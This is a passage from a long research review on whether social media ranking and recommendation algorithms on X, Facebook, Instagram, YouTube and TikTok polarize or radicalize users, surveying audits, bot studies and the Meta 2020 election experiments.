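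A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and press coverage made the finding sound more personalized than it was. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opened by saying that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". According to the paper, however, the researchers estimated one amplification score per value across all users, then compared each user with that common pattern. The result means that X tended to promote values its users rated low, but it does not establish that the algorithm had learned what each user dislikes.

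The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, preregistered study, the figures were −0.20 and +0.04. The gap between the parties therefore looks reliable, and the ranking was close to neutral for Republicans. A ranking that favoured tradition and security for users of both parties could produce this gap by itself, if Republicans prize those values more than Democrats do.

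### The role of replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. They recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours after collecting their feeds. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, so people were about as likely to reply to posts that clashed with their values as to posts that fitted them.

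Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions, but in Twitter's 2023 formula a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The researchers propose a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends them, the system treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more posts like it, and they argue with those too.

The data on this point are thin. The team had 961 interactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those interactions (6.8%) were replies, divided between two parties. They acknowledge that a larger study must test the mechanism causally. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, overstated the findings in reporting that users engage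 more with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, show the opposite pattern.

X did not respond to 404 Media, but Nikita Bier confirmed in a post about ragebait that angry replies had led people to see more of the same content. His post is stronger support for the loop than the 65 replies. He had only just moved from head of product to adviser, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Head of Product at X steps down*, so he knew the system from the inside and had little reason to invent a fault in it.

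Bier added that the boost for friends' posts, which X introduced in July 2026, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Checking that figure would require a new audit. The study's feeds date from almost two years before the change, so its results apply to an older version of X.

Feeds can be built to follow users' values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people, who used controls to set the weight of each value. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein himself sees a danger of "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match their values. Milli's team found the same trade-off when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

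### Does Facebook's ranking separate left from right?

A ranked feed could divide people by showing liberals and conservatives different news, even if its content were no more hostile than a chronological feed's. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, using aggregate data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that users could have seen in their feeds with what they did see and what they engaged with.

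They reported that segregation was high and rose at each step. They also found a large body of news with an exclusively conservative audience, and no liberal equivalent. This conservative news contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

Solomon Messing, a political scientist who used to work at Facebook, disputed the claim about ranking in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). He pointed out that the researchers found an increase in segregation when they counted links by website, but that segregation was about the same before and after ranking when they counted each web page separately.

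The segregation index can rise when counted by website even if it doesn't change when counted by page. The index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same things, to 1, when they see entirely different things. Suppose half the links available to liberals are to liberal YouTube videos and half are to stories in a liberal newspaper, while conservatives have the same split between conservative YouTube videos and a conservative newspaper. No page is available to both groups, so the index by page is 1. The index by website is only 0.5, because both groups get links to YouTube. If the algorithm then drops the YouTube links, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster, the index by website rises to 1, although the two groups were already seeing entirely different pages.

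Messing was right that segregation is better measured here by page than by website. González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that counting by website understates it. In a longer post on the dispute, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing added that many earlier studies had made the same mistake.

González-Bailón and Lazer answered in the same issue of *Science* that the overall average hides effects in opposite directions. When news was counted by page, ranking increased segregation in news shared by friends and by the Facebook pages people followed, but greatly reduced it in news from Facebook groups. They also pointed to a different measure, how much audiences cluster at the two ends of the political scale, which rose after ranking whichever way they counted. The increase was mostly on the right.

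The exchange leaves little support for the claim that Facebook's ranking drove liberals and conservatives apart overall in 2020. It does support the narrower claim that ranking separated them somewhat in some parts of the feed. Messing and his critics agree that the news available to each side was highly segregated before Facebook ranked it.

### How much comes from friends and follows?

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the political slant of individual news articles from their text. They trained a language model on expert ratings and applied it to about a million articles that leading American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

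On Facebook, the articles Republicans clicked on were, on average, well to the right of those Democrats clicked on. The gap was 89% of the distance between a typical *New York Times* article and a typical Fox News one. It was also 53% larger than it appears when each article is assigned its outlet's average slant. Of the gap in clicks, 83% was already present in the articles that people's feeds showed them.

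The algorithm accounts for only part of that 83%. The researchers estimated that a feed simply reflecting what people's friends shared would have produced at least 60% of the actual gap in exposure. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its friendship figures come from an older study. The rest of the gap includes the effects of followed pages as well as ranking, so ranking's own share could be well below 40%.

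The same team also tracked a panel of people across the web. The gap in slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats read was about the same whether they reached news through social media or went directly to news sites' homepages. Among homepage readers, the gap came almost entirely from choosing different outlets, but Republicans and Democrats who came from social media also read different articles from the same outlet.

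Duskin and colleagues studied the effects of follows and ranking separately on Twitter during the American midterm elections of November 2022. They created 20 automated accounts that each started by following one Senate candidate. The accounts then followed more people, either people their existing contacts had retweeted or people Twitter suggested. Twice a day, the researchers collected 50 tweets from each account's ranked feed and 50 from its chronological one. Eighteen accounts yielded complete data.

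The team scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Moving from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted the average score 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning rather than a left-leaning network shifted it by 1.54, about thirteen times as much. Duskin and colleagues conclude that people's choices matter more than the algorithm and that the results rebut the filter bubble idea.

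The accounts' networks only partly reflect choice, since half of the accounts had followed Twitter's own suggestions. The comparison is also between a nearly complete change in the politics of the accounts followed and a change of feed. Because the accounts never liked, reposted or replied to anything, the algorithm had no reactions to learn from. The audit therefore leaves out the feedback loop that Epstein's team suspects, and 0.12 may be too low for an active user.

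Tweets by politicians made up 5.4% of the ranked feed, compared with 2.9% of the chronological one. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one false or unsupported rumour about the election in 28% of their sessions with the ranked feed and 14% with the chronological one, while other accounts saw no significant change. The ranked feed contained far fewer links to unreliable websites, mainly because it contained far fewer links of any kind. For left-leaning and neutral accounts, unreliable sites made up a larger share of the links in the ranked feed.

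The small shift to the right had a precedent. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), by Huszár and other Twitter researchers, reported a randomised experiment in which the ranked timeline amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets overall. The experiment took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his ownership cannot be the original cause. A later content analysis of X by Gauthier and colleagues also found that ranking amplified conservative posts. On Facebook in 2020, by contrast, ranking seems to have shown both liberals and conservatives more liberal news. Messing suspects this was because conservative posts more often broke the platform's rules. Engagement-based ranking evidently does not always favour the same political side.

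### From the feed to the reader

Audits, like experiments, can miss ranking's effects on what people post, because those posts appear in the chronological feed too. The chronological feed also includes posts from accounts that people followed after finding them through the ranked feed. An audit could therefore find a small difference between the two feeds even if ranking had made the posts in both much angrier.

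An audit also cannot show that seeing more of something changes people. Milli's team came closest, by asking how each political tweet made participants feel about the two sides. But participants were reacting to a single tweet they had just read, and they had agreed to read and rate every one. On their own phones, they might have scrolled past most of them. The researchers accept that the effect may not last. Someone who sees eight more hostile tweets per hundred political tweets may come to dislike the other side or may stop noticing the hostility, and an audit of the feed cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

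## Do video recommendations lead viewers to extreme material?

The "rabbit hole" claim is that recommendations move ordinary viewers, step by step, towards more extreme videos than they would have chosen. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this from a filter bubble because a rabbit hole also requires the material to become more extreme over time.

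The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme material in a 2018 *New York Times* article. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube itself attributed 70% of viewing time to recommendations, which made the worry plausible.

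### Early audits with empty accounts

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, divided 349 channels into mainstream media, the white nationalist alt-right and two milder groups. They analysed 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on the milder channels. The comments show that people moved to more extreme channels but don't establish the reason. Someone might become more extreme because of friends, events or another website, and then look for videos to match.

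The team also collected over two million recommendations and found some routes from milder channels to more extreme ones. By contrast, Ledwich and Zaitsev studied about 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral channels over radical ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

Neither audit could settle the question. Both used accounts with no watch history, as Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Tufekci claimed that YouTube detects a viewer's leanings and then recommends more extreme videos, but an account with no history gives YouTube no leanings to detect. Such an account also can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

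YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) announced that the company had made over 30 changes since January to reduce recommendations of "borderline content and harmful misinformation". It reported that Americans were watching an average of 70% less of this material through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. The company did not say how much people had been watching before, but a fall that large implies that recommendations had been responsible for at least some of the viewing. Most of the better studies use data from after these changes.

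### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses browsing records for 309,813 American desktop users from 2016 to 2019. If recommendations led people to the far right, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session, and in longer sessions. The researchers found neither pattern.

Of the far-right videos people watched, 36% came directly after another YouTube video, 41% after a visit to another website and 8% after the YouTube homepage. The homepage also consists largely of recommendations, so the algorithm could account for around 44% of these views. It might account for more, because the records could miss recommendations that people opened from background tabs. But people who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average user to read far-right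 news elsewhere, which suggests that many were already interested in far-right material when they came to YouTube.

A slow drift over months would not show up within a session, but the far-right audience did not grow over the four years. Its share of viewing time did rise, from 0.17% to 0.30%. The share for "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposition to progressive politics, grew much faster, from 0.31% to 1.02%. These channels did not seem to lead viewers to the far right. An anti-woke viewer had a 2% chance of moving to the far-right group by the next month, while a far-right viewer had a 6% chance of moving the other way.

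These records do not include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, collected those too, through a browser extension that 1,181 Americans used in the second half of 2020. The researchers classed some channels as "alternative" and others, further out, as extremist. They then counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions in turn:

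| Condition (each row adds to the ones above) | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was more extreme than the channel they had been watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

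The last row represents roughly 110 of 1.1 million video views, or about three for each person affected. Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

Most of the audience for extremist channels was already committed. About 85% of views came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel, and 47% followed a visit to a site outside YouTube. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on these videos. Heavy viewers tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier.

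The study makes it unlikely that rabbit holes were common among desktop viewers in late 2020. But the study would count someone who followed a recommendation in 2017, subscribed and kept watching as a willing subscriber in 2020. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figures as a lower bound. Even a 3% rate would mean 7.5 million people if it held for all of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users.

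### Bots that follow only recommendations

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used 125 real viewing histories to separate viewers' choices from the algorithm's. They deliberately included 93 with a lot of far-right material. For each history, four bots with separate accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

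The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. The recommendations also did not become more extreme from one step to the next. When the researchers switched bots from a far-right history to a centrist one, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

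This is strong evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not push passive viewers towards the extremes, but weaker evidence about people who choose their own videos. A sidebar with one extreme video among 30 is moderate on average, but a curious viewer may pick the extreme one every time. Earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped the real viewers' preferences.

Haroon and colleagues found a tiny effect in the other direction. They trained each of 100,000 bots on 100 videos of one political leaning, then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Among videos that matched the bot's leaning, the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing ones, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

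As the bots followed recommendations, the share from "problematic" channels also grew. It never exceeded 2.5%, but about a third of the bots encountered at least one such recommendation. The researchers counted socialist and religious conservative channels as problematic, alongside QAnon and white identitarian ones, so many of these encounters may have been harmless.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

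Extreme recommendations would matter less if they didn't change viewers' opinions. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website built to resemble YouTube, manipulating over 130,000 recommendations.

The first three experiments used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others three did. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

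The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. For instance, the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose fell by 12 percentage points. But opinions barely moved. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and compared the two kinds of recommendations in four groups in each experiment. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant effect, with conservative shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so a large effect probably would have shown up.

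The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The researchers had to build the escalating series themselves because, in their data, YouTube tended to recommend slightly more moderate videos after an extreme one. Escalation had no detectable effect, although moderates' opinions did depend on whether they had watched liberal or conservative videos. The experiment divided 1,032 people among eight groups, so it could have missed a small effect.

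These results make it hard to believe that one evening of slanted recommendations radicalises the typical viewer. Liu and colleagues stress that years of exposure might still do so, or that a small group might be unusually susceptible. The findings are also limited by the choice of gun control and the minimum wage as topics, since most Americans have already heard both sides. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which feature in many of the stories behind the claim that recommendations radicalise viewers.

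In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) studied a year of real viewing between two surveys. They compared 52 Americans who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause with 286 whose answers had changed little. The videos the first group watched contained about 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance.

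The timing does not fit a rabbit hole, though. Over the year, anger fell by about 30% in the first group's videos and rose by 11% in the other group's. The channels the first group particularly favoured were mostly news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox. The researchers had no record of recommendations, so the difference between the groups could come from the algorithm, the viewers' own interests or the coverage of that year's events.

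### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

TikTok's algorithm has more control over what people watch than YouTube's, because its main feed plays one recommended video after another. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited it with bots in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They did 323 week-long runs, each with a new account that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most bots spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either pro-Democratic or pro-Republican accounts, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

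Republican bots received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic bots did. Democratic bots received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Public engagement figures such as likes and views did not explain the gap. But the accounts used for training were not perfectly matched. Eight of the twelve Democratic accounts belonged to office-holders, while the Republican accounts more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may recommend different things to the two audiences.

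A partisan skew is also different from a rabbit hole. Political videos surged right after the training, then became less common as the bots kept watching. Feeds on both sides became more partisan as the election approached, but the researchers started with new accounts every week. This trend therefore reflects a change in what TikTok recommended to new users, not the gradual radicalisation of any one account.

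Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 real TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own party over the past year. This fits the audit, but the year included Trump's election victory, and the survey measured people's impressions rather than their feeds.

The skew on TikTok does not seem to be a general feature of video platforms. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit using 360 bots, found the opposite skew. Yet Liu and colleagues describe a study by Brown and others in which real users clicked through recommendations on their own YouTube accounts, and the results leaned slightly right for everyone.

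Recommendations on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, seem to lead away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election. In both cases, entertainment soon made up most of the recommendations. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, also found that chains drifted off topic, and that the pattern differed between politically sensitive and general subjects. Both studies traced recommendations rather than the habits of real viewers.

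## What happened when Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms were switched off?

In the autumn of 2020, Meta and outside academics changed what tens of thousands of Americans saw on Facebook and Instagram, and surveyed them about politics before and after the presidential election. The feeds changed a great deal, but the participants' political attitudes hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about what this result implies.

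### Who controlled what

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. The two leads had the final say over the analysis plans and the text, and registered the plans before they had any data. Meta could not block publication. It covered the costs but did not pay the academics, although nine of the academics on one study disclosed other financial ties to the company, such as grants, fees or shares. The project also produced the study of segregated news exposure that Messing disputed.

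Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) quotes his conclusion that the work was rigorous and carefully checked, but that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta helped choose the research questions, though it couldn't suppress unwelcome findings.

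Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to the feed experiments, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Three experiments then changed people's feeds from 24 September to 23 December. Participants took two surveys before the changes, one in October and two after the election. A fourth experiment paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram until the election was over.

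### Three changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook users and some Instagram users from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on competitors instead. According to Prithvi Iyer's summary, they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

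On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil content as the ranked one, but it contained more political content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Over three months, switching to the chronological feed did not significantly affect issue polarization (how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy), affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

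One possible reason is that the chronological feed was better in some ways and worse in others. If insults and false stories both polarise people, the effects of seeing fewer insults and more false stories could cancel out. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, add that the results depend heavily on which posts a chronological feed includes. They expect that a feed of only friends' original posts would have performed very differently from Facebook's, which also included posts from groups and pages.

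The second experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They spent only about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. They also knew less about current events, although it is uncertain whether this would hold for all users. The researchers detected no change in polarization or other political opinions.

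The third experiment was the most direct test of the echo chamber idea. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, as estimated by its software. Like-minded posts fell from 143 to 92 a day for the average participant. Posts from the other side increased, but neutral ones increased more.

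| Facebook feed | Share of posts from like-minded sources | Share of posts from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in claims that suited the participant's party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111) toward more partisan choices, the opposite of what the echo chamber idea predicts. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight measures. None of their 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people who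 had seen the most like-minded content, was significant.

People's political reading changed less than it might seem from these percentages, because politics made up only 6.9% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook. Someone who sees 267 posts a day would therefore see about 18 political ones, roughly ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes three or four, while the person's television, friends and other websites stay the same. Participants were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

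### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

If the ranked feed were strongly polarising its users, those who left would probably become at least slightly less polarised, though deactivation doesn't isolate the effects of ranking. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the experiment measures the effect of staying off for the other five weeks.

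Most people in the deactivation group stayed off the platform as agreed. Only 15–20% used it on a given day, compared with about 90% beforehand. The group spent some of the time they saved on other social apps but very little on news apps. Those who left Facebook used news apps for about one extra minute a day.

The table shows each effect's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A negative number means deactivation lowered the outcome.

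| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization (SD) | −0.062 to 0.000 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Issue polarization (SD) | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate (SD) | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge (SD) | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Favourability towards Trump (SD) | −0.030 to 0.005 | −0.014 to 0.021 |
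| Turnout (percentage points) | within about ±1.6 | within about ±1.6 |

The best estimate is that affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD on each platform. The Facebook result was barely significant on its own (p = 0.049), but it was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, which is needed because some will appear significant by chance. Allcott and colleagues call the effect small compared with the long-term rise in affective polarization, which has averaged 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Still, if the estimate were right, five weeks off Facebook would have reversed about a year and a half of that rise.

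Leaving Facebook did change other outcomes. Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations (SD), mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, nearly a fifth of the gap between graduates and non-graduates. They also seemed slightly better at recognising false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction.

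The result for voting also fell just short of the researchers' threshold. They counted a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026 (range −0.046 to −0.005), equivalent to 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden. An effect of that size could decide a close election. But participants' opinion of Trump barely changed, and the researchers would have expected such a small change to shift the voting average by only about 0.008, so 0.026 is probably an overestimate.

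An earlier experiment found a larger effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections, and issue polarization fell significantly, by 0.10 standard deviations. The later team suggests that in a presidential year, voters may hear so much about politics elsewhere that losing one source makes little difference.

### The emergency measures

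Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of rising political polarization. A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the original article had not reported them.

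Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate Meta dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual from election day until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that difference.

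The measures probably don't explain all of the difference between the feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise the ranked feed's figure to about 78, still well below 100, and the cut covers only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

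The results on political attitudes are harder to interpret because the experiment may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of the ranked one. The same applies to the other two feed experiments, which ran over the same dates. It matters less for the deactivation study, which ended the day after the election, although some of the measures began earlier. According to Prithvi Iyer, a later study from the Meta project found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to almost zero in the two weeks before the vote.

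*Science*, which had published the article by Guess and colleagues, printed the criticism with an editorial drawing attention to it. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, didn't think the criticism warranted a correction but wanted people who cited the article to know of the concerns. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time, and both sides of the project maintained that the company had no control over the article's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a fair caveat about other algorithms, but readers could not have learned from it that the algorithm being studied had changed halfway through.

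*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a broader critique of such collaborations, objects that the academics also relied on Meta's software to classify users and posts, which makes the findings hard for others to replicate.

### Stable attitudes and slow effects

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder, a psychologist at Berkeley, were not surprised that attitudes hardly changed. People have fairly stable opinions on subjects they consider important, and changing one source of information for a few weeks rarely changes those opinions measurably. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample had also found that big changes to the algorithm had no effect on users' well-being, and concluded that surveys of general feelings were the wrong tool. Iyer and Schroeder recommend also asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they have recently seen something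 that made them angry.

The surveys could detect small effects. They picked up changes in news knowledge of 0.1 SD and, in a separate analysis of the people who left Facebook, an improvement in emotional state of 0.06 SD. But a much smaller effect could still matter. Suppose Facebook had caused the entire yearly rise in affective polarization of 0.021 SD, and that leaving it reversed the process at the same speed. Five weeks away would then lower polarization by only 0.002 SD, which no experiment of this size could detect. The studies therefore rule out a fast effect but provide almost no evidence about a slow one.

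The same arithmetic also limits what critics can claim. If the estimated effect of 0.03 SD in five weeks were real and continued at that rate, it would reach about 0.3 SD in a year, roughly 15 times the actual trend. So either the effect levels off quickly or most of the estimate is noise.

Another difficulty is that all four experiments took something away from people who had used it for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to testing a language app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. A chronological feed may also still reflect past ranking, because it includes accounts that people followed on the algorithm's suggestion.

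Nyhan and colleagues accept that they could not measure the effects of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them. They chose to remove content rather than add it for ethical reasons. They found no sign that results differed by age or by years on Facebook. This is some evidence against a lasting effect that builds up with use, but only weak evidence against a lasting effect that sets in soon after people join.

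### When everyone else keeps the old feed

Nearly all of the participants' friends were still using the ordinary algorithm. If a friend reshared a post from the ranked feed, it could appear in a participant's chronological feed. The experiment therefore compared full exposure to ranking with reduced exposure rather than none, which tends to make any effect look smaller.

Participants also influence their friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed American users a button for announcing that they had voted, along with a count of others who had done so. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Studying only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

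No one knows whether political hostility spreads in the same way. If it did, and everyone left Facebook at once, the largest fall in affective polarization compatible with the deactivation data would grow from about 0.06 SD to 0.35 SD, a substantial change. But if the effect on individuals is zero, spreading would not amplify it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that experiments on individuals will usually underestimate the effect on society, though they note that some kinds of feedback dampen an effect or even reverse it. The possibility of an underestimate is a good reason not to treat these results as proof that the algorithms are harmless, but it is not evidence of harm.

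Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same feed. Technology companies have long done this when testing their own products, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise the Meta project for assigning people individually. However, a study with a few hundred clusters is much less precise than one with 20,000 individuals, and people in those clusters would still hear the same politicians as everyone else.

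An average can also hide effects on particular people. In the deactivation study, Facebook lowered belief in the legitimacy of the election among heavier users, though not among users as a whole. Iyer and Schroeder suspect that the largest effects are on what politicians and publishers produce, and a survey of ordinary users cannot detect those effects.

The results apply to one country during one unusual election, and repeating the experiments would require Meta's help. Tucker, who co-led the project, later wrote with Jenny Allen that such cooperation is rare (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Other researchers have since experimented on X without the company's help, and they did detect effects on attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that attitudes changed when people switched the algorithm on but not when they switched it off.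 Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found changes within ten days (2024, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

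## What happened when X's algorithm was switched on, and when feeds were re-ranked?

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. The Meta experiments of 2020 had only switched the algorithm off. Some X users had chosen the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

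### Seven weeks on X

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey in July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, then surveyed them again. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed, X's default, before the study, and 24% had been using the chronological one.

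The study is therefore two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
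| Calling the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacking a positive view of Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Index of all policy and news questions | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table.

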